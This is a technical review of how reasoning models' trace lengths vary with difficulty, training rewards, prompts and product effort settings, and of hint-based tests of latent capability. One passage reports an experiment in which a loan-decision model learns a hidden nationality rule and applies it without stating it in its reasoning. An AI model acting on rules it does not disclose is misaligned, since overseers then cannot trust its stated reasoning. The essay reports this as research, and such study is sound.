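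Another weakness of sorting problems by a model's own success rate is that this measure of difficulty comes from the model itself. Human solving time is an independent measure. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study in which Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, then timed the people and counted the models' tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the correlation between DeepSeek-R1's reasoning length and human time was 0.97 across problem types and averaged 0.57 within a type.

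The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it rests on seven points and the problem types differ enormously, from plain arithmetic to ARC puzzles, where the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. The 0.57 correlation matters more because it compares problems of the same type. That relationship is real, but human time accounts for only about a third of the variation in length.

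Hu and Wang found positive correlations of 0.24 to 0.91 in six of the tasks for two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They also compared easier and harder arithmetic, such as sums with and without carrying, or sums of two numbers and of three. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons. These were 16 comparisons repeated at three settings, so they are weaker evidence than 48 separate ones, but they show that length responds to small differences in difficulty.

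*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used 50 items built on pseudowords, invented strings that look like real words. o4-mini used more tokens on the items that took people longer, but this pattern did not hold generally across the reasoning models. A string may be hard for people to read for reasons that have little to do with what a model has to work out.

### Many attempts at one problem

All of the comparisons above average over attempts or use a single one, so they show little about how length varies between attempts at the same problem. Hassid and colleagues compared the shortest and longest of the 20 attempts at each problem. On the mathematics problems, the longest trace was roughly two to three times the length of the shortest. The longest traces averaged 24,615 tokens for R1-670B and 19,233 for R1-32B, while the shortest averaged 12,750 and 5,791.

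This range is surprisingly narrow. If every token had the same chance of ending the search, the shortest of 20 attempts would on average be a twentieth of the typical length. For R1-670B that would be about 950 tokens, less than a tenth of the actual figure. The constant-chance search therefore describes these models poorly on these problems. They seem to do a lot of work in every attempt before they become likely to finish.

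There is also little sign of a separate group of quick answers. If a tenth of the attempts at a problem were quick, a sample of 20 would contain at least one about 88% of the time, so the shortest trace would usually be very short. Because the measurements are averages over many problems, a few problems could still have two groups. Checking that would take more attempts per problem, as in *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), which has 100 traces from Qwen3-8B for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

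The shortest attempt was also usually more likely to be correct than a random one. On the mathematics problems, LN-Super-49B was correct in 63.4% of its shortest attempts, 47.7% of random attempts and 28.9% of its longest attempts. For R1-670B, the figures were 83.3%, 78.2% and 58.9%.

Attempts of intermediate length are sometimes the most accurate. The original DeepSeek-R1 attempted each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems 50 times, and on several problems its accuracy rose with length, peaked and then fell. Rescaling each problem's lengths to run from 0 to 1 and averaging over the problems gives the same shape. R1-670B's shortest attempts at the 2024 problems were no more accurate than random attempts (83.3% against 83.8%).

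Regardless of how long it reasoned, DeepSeek-R1 was right when multiplying numbers of up to six digits and almost always wrong when the numbers had more than twelve. Accuracy rose and then fell with reasoning length only between those sizes. Length is related to accuracy on problems that a model solves in some attempts but not others, so a test set with few such problems may show no within-problem relationship.

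### Why long traces are often wrong

When traces from many problems are pooled, wrong answers will be more common among long traces even if length has no effect within any problem, because hard problems produce both long traces and many wrong answers. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe. Errors clustered among extremely long responses on HiToM, the most complex of three benchmarks. The pattern was weaker on ToMATO and weakest on ToMBench. The paper's explanation is that slow thinking becomes counterproductive on complex tasks, but the hardest questions within HiToM could produce the same cluster.

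Comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem rules out differences between problems as the cause of a gap in length. *ShorterBetter* (2025) sampled ten attempts at each of 150 problems from two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, and kept the problems with both right and wrong answers. The wrong attempts were longer by an average of 5,541 tokens in one model and 5,910 in the other. This is further evidence against the constant-chance model, in which right and wrong attempts would have the same lengths.

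The most likely explanation is that traces get long because the model is stuck. A model that finds a convincing solution can stop, while one that has started down a wrong path keeps trying until it settles for an answer or reaches the token limit. If so, most attempts still running after 20,000 tokens are stuck. A model can also produce a long wrong answer by rejecting the right one and continuing, as Qwen3-8B did with 97 in the earlier example. Stopping earlier would have saved the answer there, but it wouldn't help a stuck model, because the length is a result of the failure.

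The models' wording is consistent with both. Hassid and colleagues counted words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. On the mathematics problems, R1-32B's correct traces averaged 95 of these words and its incorrect traces averaged 352. Longer traces have room for more such words, but correct traces usually had fewer even when the researchers compared traces of similar length, though R1-670B was the exception on mathematics.

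*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the data from de Varda's study and found that ARC puzzles that took people longer also drew longer traces from models, although the correlations were only 0.16 to 0.30. On the same puzzle, however, people spent longer on successful attempts than on failed ones, while models produced longer traces when they failed. The ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people.

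A plausible reason is that some people give up. Among failed human attempts, the fastest quarter made a median of 16 changes to the grid, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter. Models trained to keep working may not quit early in this way. However, Wang had only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the comparison is between different models on the same puzzle, and a puzzle that is especially hard for one model may lead it both to write more and to fail. Results on a relational reasoning task were less clear, partly because each model made only five to eight errors.

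Attempts that never produce an answer can exaggerate the link between length and error. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) includes problems too large for the models to handle reliably. The median trace there had about 2,100 tokens when the answer was correct, 2,700 when it was wrong and 6,400 when there was no answer. Nearly all the traces without an answer had reached the token limit. Traces with wrong answers were only modestly longer than those with correct ones, so counting the unanswered traces as wrong would make the link look much stronger, partly because of the limit.

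### Working after the answer is found

Correct traces can also be long because of what researchers call overthinking. When Srivastava and colleagues asked for 846 divided by 18, the instruct model Phi-4 gave the answer, 47, in 47 tokens. Phi-4-reasoning found the answer by long division, then multiplied 47 by 18 to check it, factored both numbers, and estimated 900 divided by 20. It used 1,456 tokens, most of them after it had the answer.

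To see how common this is, they classified about 5,000 responses by hand. Repeated checking was the main pattern in 41% of Phi-4-reasoning's long traces, irrelevant exploration in 22%, self-contradiction in 18%, and useful breakdown of the problem in only 16%. The proportions for Qwen3 were similar.

These labels depend on the annotators' judgement of what was useful and on knowing the correct answer, but the model isn't given that answer. A second check that changes nothing looks unnecessary in hindsight, but it would have been useful if the first calculation had contained an error. This objection is stronger for hard problems than for 846 divided by 18, where three checks are hard to justify.

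A larger problem is that the paper's formal definition doesn't establish whether a model could have stopped earlier and still been right. It counts a model as overthinking on a task if some more concise model is at least as accurate. Phi-4-reasoning meets this definition because it averaged 6,066 tokens and 72.2% accuracy, against 379 tokens and 78.9% for Phi-4. But longer output can also come with higher accuracy. In the smaller pair, Phi-4-mini-reasoning wrote almost eleven times as much as Phi-4-mini and scored 70.2% against 54.8%.

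Limiting the same model's reasoning length is a better test. On GSM8K's school arithmetic problems, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,388 tokens without a tight limit, and a limit that removed nearly half of those tokens barely reduced its accuracy. So the second half of the trace was unnecessary for many of these problems.

Some of the variation in length comes from how many interim guesses a model makes before settling on a final answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) counts these guesses in traces from gpt-oss-20b. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the median trace with no interim guess had 252 tokens. The median rose steadily with the number of guesses, to over 1,000 tokens for traces with more than six. A model that works in distinct rounds can therefore still produce a continuous range of lengths, because the number of rounds varies.

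Because of overthinking, the long group can also include problems that the model could have solved without deliberation. For example, a model might solve an easy problem in fifty tokens and then check its answer for another thousand.

### Length that comes from the wording

A model can use different numbers of tokens on the same problem when only the presentation changes. In the logic study, one of the invented names, ZENT, has the same truth table as XOR, and every prompt included the table. At five operations, GPT-4o averaged 357 tokens on ZENT, against 187 or about 300 on XOR, depending on which of the two published figures is right. Rao and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy. Since the logic was the same, the extra tokens on ZENT came from its unfamiliar name.

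GPT-4o's one-token answers also show how much a response's length can depend on its first token. A response that opens with "True" ends there, while one that opens with a word of explanation runs to several hundred tokens. If both openings are fairly likely, ordinary random sampling will produce two groups of lengths across repeated attempts at the same problem.

The prompt also has a large effect on reasoning length. Srivastava and colleagues tried three prompts on Phi-4-reasoning. With the standard prompt, the model averaged 6,066 tokens and 72.2% accuracy. Asking for only the final answer reduced this to 3,457 tokens and 70.9%, and asking for "minimal tokens" reduced it to 2,235 tokens and 68.3%. The last prompt therefore cut length by 63% and accuracy by about four percentage points. Most of the original length resulted from how the model responds to the standard prompt, and only a smaller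 part was needed for the answers it got right.

Irrelevant text can also lengthen a trace. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (2025), Rajeev and colleagues added unrelated sentences to mathematics problems, such as a remark that cats sleep for most of their lives. Reasoning models then made more errors and often wrote longer responses.

Question length can create a misleading correlation between human response times and model token counts, because people take longer to read a long question and a model may write more when there is more text to restate. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), which tests choosing the better explanation of some facts, item length had a correlation of 0.67 with human response time. The researchers therefore removed the variation that prompt length could predict from both the human times and the token counts.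 The correlation between the two remained highly significant for gpt-oss-120b, so prompt length doesn't explain all of it. Comparisons that skip this step probably overstate how closely reasoning length follows difficulty.

### When harder problems get shorter traces

Reasoning length rises with difficulty only up to a point. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple compared reasoning models with similar models that didn't write long traces. They used puzzles whose size they could increase step by step, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

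The paper describes three regimes based on puzzle size. On small puzzles, the models without long reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds failed completely. The average reasoning length rose with puzzle size until near the point of complete failure, then began to fall, even though the models were well below their token limit.

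The main objection is that the models had to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that could work out the method but did not write out thousands of moves would get the same score as one that could not work out the method. The puzzle takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves with $n$ disks, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 32,767 for fifteen. In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen pointed out that the longest lists would not fit within the token limit and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

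This is convincing for the largest puzzles, and it offers a simple explanation for the shorter traces, because a model may stop early when a complete answer is impractical. It explains less at ten disks, where the full list of moves fits comfortably. Adding disks also makes the puzzle longer more than it makes it deeper, because the same short procedure generates the moves for any number of disks. It mostly increases what Lee, Rush and Vafa call the run length. The three regimes may therefore look different for problems that are hard because they require an insight.

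The fall in length still makes a pooled distribution hard to interpret, because a peak at the short end can include both puzzles that the model solved at once and puzzles that it abandoned. Splitting the lengths by whether the answer was correct would separate most of these cases, but it would not show whether the abandoned puzzles were too hard for the model or only had solutions that were too long to write out.

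## How training and serving shape the distribution

Developers influence reasoning lengths through their choice of training rewards and serving settings. Either can split the lengths into two groups, or hide such a split, even when the problems stay the same.

### Rewarding a model for skipping the trace

Models like DeepSeek-R1 write their reasoning trace between an opening and a closing marker. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, added three dots after the opening marker. A small model trained on R1's traces then sometimes closed the trace at once and answered, and sometimes reasoned as usual. Whether it reasoned had little to do with a problem's difficulty. When they sorted the MATH-500 problems into eight levels of difficulty, the model skipped the trace about equally often at every level, and telling it to decide by difficulty didn't help. Qwen3-8B even skipped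 the trace more often on AIME 2024 (12.5%) than on the much easier MATH-500 (3.1%).

AutoThink, the training method in the same paper, uses reinforcement learning to tie the choice to the problem. With a trace, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Without a trace, a correct answer earns 2 and a wrong one loses 1. If the model succeeds with probability $p_t$ when it writes a trace and $p_n$ when it skips it, the expected rewards are $p_t$ and $2p_n - (1-p_n) = 3p_n - 1$. Skipping pays when

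$$p_n > \frac{1+p_t}{3}.$$

If the model always solves a problem with a trace, skipping the trace earns a higher expected reward once the model succeeds more than two thirds of the time without one. The reward therefore favors skipping on easy problems even when this lowers accuracy considerably. If the model never solves a problem either way, writing a trace is still the better choice, because a wrong answer loses no points after a trace but loses one point without it. Problems the model cannot solve therefore get long responses, as do problems that deliberation helps it solve. As in the earlier threshold argument, the better choice can change abruptly even when success rates vary continuously.

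In practice, this reward soon led the model to write a trace every time. When Tu and colleagues added a preference for short answers, it soon stopped writing traces altogether. The first stage of AutoThink therefore penalises whichever mode takes up too much of a training batch. With a target share of 50%, if 80% of a batch uses traces, a correct answer with a trace earns 0.4 points instead of 1, and a wrong one loses 0.6. After 200 steps, the model wrote a trace 54% of the time. When Tu and colleagues set the target to 80%, it wrote one every time. Whether the distribution had a short group therefore depended on the target share they chose.

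The second stage removes this balancing and allows longer responses. The third adds a small length term to the reward. A correct answer one standard deviation longer than the other correct answers to the same problem loses about 0.05 points, while a wrong answer one standard deviation longer than the other wrong ones gains about 0.05. The reward therefore encourages long wrong answers, so this model may produce them because of its training as well as because it gets stuck.

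AdaptThink, another method from 2025, uses a simpler reward: one point for a correct answer, plus a small fixed bonus $\delta$ for skipping the trace. Skipping gives a higher expected reward when $p_n + \delta > p_t$, so $\delta$ sets how much accuracy the model may give up to save tokens. On problems the model can't solve either way, this reward favours short answers, while AutoThink's favours long ones. The same unsolved problems could therefore fall into different length groups for two equally able models trained with different rewards.

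### Two modes without two peaks

After AutoThink training, the small model's responses to the MATH-500 problems averaged 5,090 tokens with a trace and 1,592 without one. It was right in 56% of the responses with a trace and 90% of those without, presumably because it skipped the trace mostly on easy problems. The overall average was 2,195 tokens, so about 17% of the responses must have used a trace. Calculating this share from the accuracy figures gives a similar result, 18%.

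Tu and colleagues give averages rather than a histogram, so the shape is uncertain. If the log lengths in each mode were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the two means would be about $2.3\sigma$ apart. With one group more than four times the size of the other, the combined distribution would have a single peak. A model trained to have two modes could therefore show only one peak in its response lengths. Counting only the tokens inside the trace would make the two modes obvious, since every skipped trace has a length near zero.

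A model that skips the reasoning trace can still work step by step in its answer. In one problem, the model had to find the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132, then add 11. Before training, it used 2,125 tokens, more than half of them to recheck its answer of 23. After training, it skipped the trace and used 455 tokens, mostly to write out the same step-by-step calculation in its answer.

On hard problems too, much of the reasoning apparently moves past the marker that closes the trace, a problem that Tu and colleagues acknowledge. When they forced the trained model to leave every trace empty, its average accuracy over five sets of problems fell only from 51.7% to 50.9%, and its average length only from 5,108 to 4,722 tokens. On AIME 2024, it still wrote 8,668 tokens per problem. Anyone looking for direct solutions therefore has to count all the working before the final answer, on either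 side of the marker.

In one example from Tu and colleagues, the trained model used both modes on the same problem, rotating one complex number around another. It took 2,841 tokens with a trace and 1,013 without, and was right both times. They describe the problem as medium difficulty, where a threshold would produce mixed lengths, but a single chosen example can only illustrate this.

### Why easy problems get longer traces

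Other methods keep a trace on every problem but try to shorten it. They work against what *Anti-Length Shift* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls length shift, a model's tendency to write more and more on problems it can already solve.

The training algorithm Wu and colleagues used scores each attempt at a problem against the average for a group of attempts at that problem. If every attempt is correct, every score is zero, so the group doesn't push the model to change. Yet the model's responses got longer even on problems it solved on every attempt at the start of training. They also got longer on easy test problems that weren't in the training set. Supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example solutions, also lengthened the responses.

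They suggest that training on hard problems lengthens reasoning on easy ones. A model uses the same weights for every problem, so if "wait" and "however" lead to more correct answers on hard problems, training makes those words more probable on easy ones too. Each such word tends to start another stretch of reasoning. These words became more frequent on both easy and hard problems as training went on and length grew, but this is weak evidence for the mechanism because longer responses would contain more of them anyway. The growth in length on test problems is better evidence that the cause lies outside the easy problems.

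A reasoning model may therefore overthink an easy sum, and write few short traces, out of a habit carried over from olympiad questions.

### Trimming the long end

The usual remedy is a length penalty, which makes a correct answer worth less when it is long. Wu and colleagues argue that this pulls the model in two directions, because what shortens a response may not make it more accurate. Their alternative, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, leaves length out of the reward and cuts only unusually long responses to problems that the model gets right on every attempt. The cutoff is

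$$T = \mu + 3\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths in the group. The method makes a cut only if it removes at least 32 tokens.

Suppose 31 of 32 correct responses have 600 tokens and one has 3,000. The cutoff is about 1,900 tokens, so the long response loses its ending and probably its final answer. The program that checks answers marks it wrong, and the group is no longer all correct. The shortened response scores more than five standard deviations below the group average, while each of the others scores about 0.2 standard deviations above it. This may explain how cutting only about 0.5% of responses can have a large effect.

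Wu and colleagues compared several methods on a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces. LC-R1 and Laser both include response length in the reward. The table shows the average response length in tokens and the change from the original model.

| Method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13,088 | 4,026 |
| AdaptThink | 10,393 (−21%) | 2,008 (−50%) |
| LC-R1 | 7,580 (−42%) | 1,536 (−62%) |
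| Laser | 5,890 (−55%) | 1,883 (−53%) |
| Dynamic Outlier Truncation | 4,903 (−63%) | 1,293 (−68%) |

AdaptThink shortened responses much more on the easier set, which is consistent with skipping the reasoning on many easy problems and leaving it mostly unchanged on hard ones. Laser shortened both sets by about the same proportion, which seems more like a general shift toward shorter responses. But LC-R1 also shortened responses more on the easier set, without training the model to choose between reasoning and skipping it. Average lengths therefore aren't enough to distinguish this kind of switching from gradual trimming, and the lengths of individual responses are needed.

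The last row is puzzling, because a method that penalises length only on problems the model reliably solves shortened the AIME responses by 63%. Accuracy there rose from 55.1% to 62.6%, so the model was not simply giving up. Part of the shortening may come from a limit of about 8,000 tokens on responses during training. A longer attempt would be cut off before reaching an answer and earn no reward, so the limit penalises length on hard problems too. With the limit at about 4,000 tokens, the average AIME response fell further, to 2,958 tokens, and accuracy was 54.8%, so the limit itself had a large effect.

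*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (ICML 2026) compares several length-control methods on several base models. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate response length in both mathematics and programming. However, the most common answer over many attempts kept getting more accurate as responses grew longer, even where single-attempt accuracy levelled off or fell.

These two results can both hold if answers vary more when responses are longer. Suppose a model with short responses is right in 45% of attempts and gives one particular wrong answer in 50%. With longer responses, it is right in only 40%, but its wrong answers are all different. The right answer is now the most common one, so a vote over the model's attempts would select it. Lower accuracy with longer responses therefore doesn't have to mean the model has lost the ability to solve the problem, because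 the capability may be latent, as it is here.

### Text that the model no longer needs

Training can also leave reasoning steps in the trace after the model has stopped depending on them. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a blog post, argues that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever text appeared in successful attempts, whether or not the text caused the success. A model may at first need to write out a rule to apply it. Later it may learn to apply the rule within its layers but keep writing it out if nothing penalises length.

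The test of this idea uses a model from *Do models say what they learn?*, an experiment by Andy Arditi and colleagues. The model wrote an analysis of each loan application and then approved or rejected it. Training rewarded decisions that matched a simple hidden rule, such as approving Canadians and rejecting Americans, and the trained model often followed the rule without mentioning it. With the analysis, it followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When Arditi made it give its recommendation immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time under the original instructions and 81.3% under instructions that no longer asked for an analysis.

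The post calls this a small reduction and attributes it to the unfamiliar format, which seems too generous. If half the applicants deserved approval under the rule, guessing would score 50%, so the model kept only about half to two thirds of its advantage over guessing. The unfamiliar format may explain some of the loss, but the analysis may also have helped the model apply the rule, so the experiment shows only that the model could often do without the text.

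Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how much a trace affects the final answer in Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning. Training made the models more accurate but didn't reliably make their answers depend more on the trace. This fits the argument that reasoning text can be vestigial, though it doesn't show that the text was once necessary.

A length penalty would probably remove much of the vestigial text, as the blog post acknowledges. So for problems it already solves internally, the same model could produce a group of short traces or a group of long ones, depending on whether its developer penalized length during training.

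### Effort settings in commercial products

Some commercial models now choose whether to write a trace. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, part of its Claude documentation, calls this adaptive thinking. On each request, Claude reasons first if that is likely to improve the answer, and otherwise answers directly. It may write no trace for a simple factual question but will write a longer one for a difficult debugging task.

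Developers can use an effort setting to influence whether and how much Claude reasons. At "low", Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks. At "medium", the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it reasons moderately and may still skip simple questions. At "high", the default for most other models, it reasons on most requests that would benefit. The top two levels, "xhigh" and "max", make reasoning more frequent and deeper, but no level guarantees a trace. An earlier version of Anthropic's page, from the time of Claude Opus 4.8, said Claude always reasoned at the top two levels. Reasoning lengths collected then and now may therefore differ at the short end, even at the same setting.

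The effort setting is a guide rather than a fixed number of tokens. A separate token limit covers the reasoning and the answer together, and can cut off either one. Developers can also add an instruction such as "Answer directly without deliberating" to a message, although Anthropic warns that this doesn't work reliably on Haiku 5.5.

Reasoning lengths pooled from real use are hard to interpret. When Claude uses tools on a task, the first request usually gets most of the reasoning, and later requests that only process a tool's results may get none. Reasoning per request also tends to shrink as a conversation gets longer. A log of such work could therefore have a large group of requests with no reasoning tokens and another with several thousand each, even if every task was equally difficult. Mixing effort settings could add more groups. The text a user sees is also a poor measure of length,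 since Claude may show only a summary of its reasoning or none of it. Anthropic reports the full number of reasoning tokens separately.

OpenAI's models also vary their effort. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) describes GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, as responding quickly to small tasks and working longer on complex ones. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 later that year, it reported that the model used fewer tokens than GPT-5 at the low percentiles of response length and more at the high ones. (The 10th percentile is the length that 10% of responses fall below.)

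This shows that the range widened, but a distribution can widen and still have one peak. For example, if the natural logs of the lengths are normally distributed and the median length is 1,000 tokens, raising the standard deviation of the logs from 0.5 to 1 lowers the 10th percentile from 527 tokens to 278 and raises the 90th from 1,898 to 3,602, while the distribution keeps a single peak. Two groups moving apart could produce similar figures. Finding a gap between groups would require many closely spaced percentiles and a sudden jump between neighbours, such as from 200 tokens at the 49th to 2,500 at the 51st.

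### A peak at exactly 516 tokens

In June 2026, a developer using the name vguptaa45 reported on the public page for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, that an unusual number of GPT-5.5 responses used exactly 516 reasoning tokens, with smaller clusters near 1,034 and 1,552. The cluster at 516 is so narrow that task difficulty can't plausibly explain it.

According to *Behind 390,195 records* (2026), a blog post about the report, the developer examined 390,195 responses from 865 sessions and found 3,363 with exactly 516 reasoning tokens. The post gives the rate as 44.0% for GPT-5.5 and 1.3% for other models, but these can't be shares of all responses, because even 1.3% of 390,195 is more than 5,000. They are probably shares of the responses that reached at least 516 tokens. The difference between GPT-5.5 and the other models is still large.

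The three clusters are 518 tokens apart, and the first is at 516 tokens, almost the same distance from zero. This regular spacing suggests that part of the software works in fixed blocks. It could stop the reasoning at the end of a block or affect only how the system counts tokens. The model might also have learned during training to stop at those points. An ordinary token limit is a poor explanation because some responses continued past 516 tokens to the later clusters.

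The blog post compares the pattern to a scheduled cutoff and says that complex tasks got quick, wrong answers. OpenAI had not publicly explained the cluster when the post appeared on 9 July 2026. Testing whether stopping at 516 tokens causes errors would require running the same tasks many times and comparing the attempts that stopped there with those that continued. Even that comparison could mislead if the model stops early for some other reason, so the best test would be to let the stopped attempts continue and see whether their answers improve.

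## Which hints let a failing model succeed

Researchers can test whether a failing model lacks only an idea by giving it part of a solution and seeing whether it finishes. Fan, Li and colleagues automated this test in *Hint Tuning* (2026) and ran it on about a thousand problems. They wanted to train reasoning models to write less, so they first had to find out how much of each reasoning trace the problem required.

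### Cutting a trace into hints

A reasoning model first writes a full trace for a problem. A program cuts the trace into episodes wherever it finds a phrase such as "wait", "hmm" or "let me reconsider". An instruct model then attempts the problem with no hint, with the first episode, with the first two, and so on, until it gives the right answer. The number of episodes it has at that point is the minimum effective hint:

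$$K^* = \min\{\,k : f(x, e_{1:k}) = y,\; 0 \le k \le N\,\}.$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, and $f$ is the instruct model's answer when given the problem $x$ followed by $e_{1:k}$, the first $k$ of the trace's $N$ episodes. If the instruct model never answers correctly, Fan and colleagues set $K^*$ to $N$.

They applied this to s1K, a set of hard problems from 16 sources, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the instruct model. It solved 35.7% of the problems without a hint (the No-Hint group) and 26.4% with part of a trace (Sparse-Hint). The other 38.2% make up the Full-Hint group, where $K^* = N$. (The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because there were 1,003 problems.)

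On three sets of competition problems, the instruct model needed the first 27.5% of a trace's episodes, which held only 11.9% of its tokens, so the early episodes must be shorter than the later ones. It solved 36% to 50% of these problems with no hint, and partial traces let it solve another 23% to 33%. It's unclear whether the second range is a share of all problems or only of those it had failed, because the paper's text and a figure caption suggest different answers.

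On 68% to 75% of problems, the instruct model succeeded with some number of episodes in the hint and then failed with more. Fan and colleagues conclude that a few pivotal episodes matter more than the amount of text, and that extra episodes can distract the model. They also found that 90% of the problems that needed a hint needed no more than the first 25 episodes. In their view, the instruct model has latent capabilities, and an early hint activates them by setting the direction.

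### Two peaks made by labelling

Fan and colleagues then used the groups to build shorter training responses. They replaced the whole trace of a No-Hint problem with a sentence such as "I don't need deep thinking", kept only the first $K^*$ episodes for a Sparse-Hint problem, and left Full-Hint traces unchanged. One No-Hint problem, for example, asks for the mean speed of molecules in radon gas. The original trace was about 5,000 tokens long, and the new response has the stock sentence followed by the answer, 169 metres per second.

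| Group | Problems | Median tokens in the trace | Median tokens after the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-Hint | 357 | 2 | 3,882 |
| Sparse-Hint | 264 | 215 | 6,522 |
| Full-Hint | 382 | 14,894 | 1,034 |

The gap in these trace lengths, which they call bimodal, exists because they deleted the traces in one group and kept them in another, so it isn't evidence of whether the problems come in two kinds. The last column also shows that most No-Hint problems don't have direct solutions in the sense used here, because thousands of tokens of working follow the trace. Adding the two medians in each row gives roughly 3,900, 6,700 and 15,900 tokens. These sums are only a rough guide to total length, but they look much more like a graded range than the trace lengths do.

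### Training on the shortened traces

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned each of four reasoning models on about 1,000 of these responses. The table shows the change from the original model, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, and the change in accuracy on AIME 2025 alone. DeepSeek trained the last three models on R1's traces.

| Model | Tokens | Accuracy (points) | Accuracy on AIME 2025 (points) |
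|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −34% | −2.9 | −11.9 |
| R1-7B | −35% | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| R1-14B | −30% | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| R1-32B | −27% | −0.7 | −0.7 |

This trade-off is worthwhile for the three R1 models on mathematics, but on programming and science questions they wrote 17% to 44% more than before.

Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell on four of the five sets, by 6.2 points on average. Its average across all five fell less because its accuracy on AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad-level problems, rose from 10.3% to 20.5%. Every AMO-Bench score in the paper is a multiple of 1/39, so the model probably solved eight problems instead of four.

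The results show that the labels help shorten traces, which doesn't require the instruct model to have latent capabilities. The labels also depend on the instruct model used for testing. Fan and colleagues used Qwen3-4B-Instruct even when training a model eight times its size. When they relabelled the problems with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, R1-14B's accuracy on AIME 2024 after training rose from 59.2% to 65.2%. $K^*$ therefore depends on the trace and the instruct model as well as the problem.

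### How much repeated attempts explain

Suppose that hints have no effect, and that an instruct model solves a certain kind of problem in 20% of attempts with or without them. If the search tries ten prefix lengths, starting from no hint, the model gets ten attempts at each problem and succeeds at least once about 89% of the time ($1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$). On average, 20% of these problems would end up in the No-Hint group, 69% in the Sparse-Hint group and 11% in the Full-Hint group. The search would appear to uncover latent capability in most of them, although the model could already solve all of them occasionally without a hint.

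The search in *Hint Tuning* is open to this objection because the paper's pseudocode tries each prefix length once and stops at the first success. The effect is probably smaller than in the example, since the average search took only three to six attempts. With five attempts, a constant 20% success rate would still put 47% of such problems in the Sparse-Hint group. Luck matters much less when success is rare, since even ten attempts at a 2% success rate would produce a success only 18% of the time.

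Retries from a fixed point show how unreliable a single attempt is. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) cuts failed traces back to the last valid step before the error and generates several new continuations from there. Some traces fail on every retry, but others reach the right answer at least once.

Chance could also produce much of the non-monotonic success. If a key episode raised the success rate to 80% and later episodes had no effect, the instruct model would succeed at all of the next ten prefix lengths only 11% of the time, so most such problems would look non-monotonic. If Fan and colleagues' success curves use one attempt per length, as the labels do, they can't show that extra episodes distract the model. A few dozen attempts at each length would settle this, because a real distraction would lower the success rate.

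An experimenter could measure the benefit of the hints themselves by giving the instruct model as many attempts without a hint as with one. Some of the attempts without a hint should include a placebo, text of the same length and format with no useful content, because any extra text in a prompt might change how a model works. İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, ran this kind of comparison with small programming models on 40 tasks they had failed to solve. With four attempts per task, the models passed the screening tests on 10 tasks when given real information about their errors and on 12 when given a placebo.

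This shows why comparing a hint with no hint at all isn't enough, but it doesn't show that trace prefixes work as placebos, because an error report is not a step of a solution.

### What a prefix gives away

Fan and colleagues take their hints from a reasoning model that may have solved the problem. They report that 421 of about 1,000 traces were correct. A prefix of a correct trace may already contain the answer, which the instruct model could copy.

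The way they cut the traces makes this more likely, because reasoning models often write "wait" just after reaching an answer, before checking it, so an episode can end right after the answer appears. The published procedure has no step for removing answers. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) located the candidate answers in traces from eight reasoning models and found that more than 90% of the later rounds of checking only confirmed the answer the model already had.

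Their figures also suggest that this leakage is limited. Between 17% and 48% of the tokens came after the first candidate answer, depending on the model, so that answer typically appears more than halfway through. A prefix with 11.9% of the tokens would usually stop well before it. But the first answer comes earlier on easier problems, which an instruct model is also most likely to solve with a short hint.

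In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) checked whether their hints leaked answers. They gave ten reasoning models the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's trace, using only mathematics problems that each model had solved at most once in eight attempts. On average, 18.6% of these partial traces already contained the right answer. The success rate with hints averaged 26.7%, but was at most 9.2% on a smaller set of problems that all ten models had trouble with. Models sometimes rejected a correct answer in the trace and went on to a wrong one.

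This looks much worse for latent capability than *Hint Tuning* does, and a likely reason is the choice of problems. Li and Goyal gave a hint only after at least seven failures in eight attempts, while Fan and colleagues started the search after one failure. The experiments also differ in that Li and Goyal tested reasoning models, which had to continue another model's trace as if it were their own. A model may do badly at that even when it could use the same idea in a clearer form.

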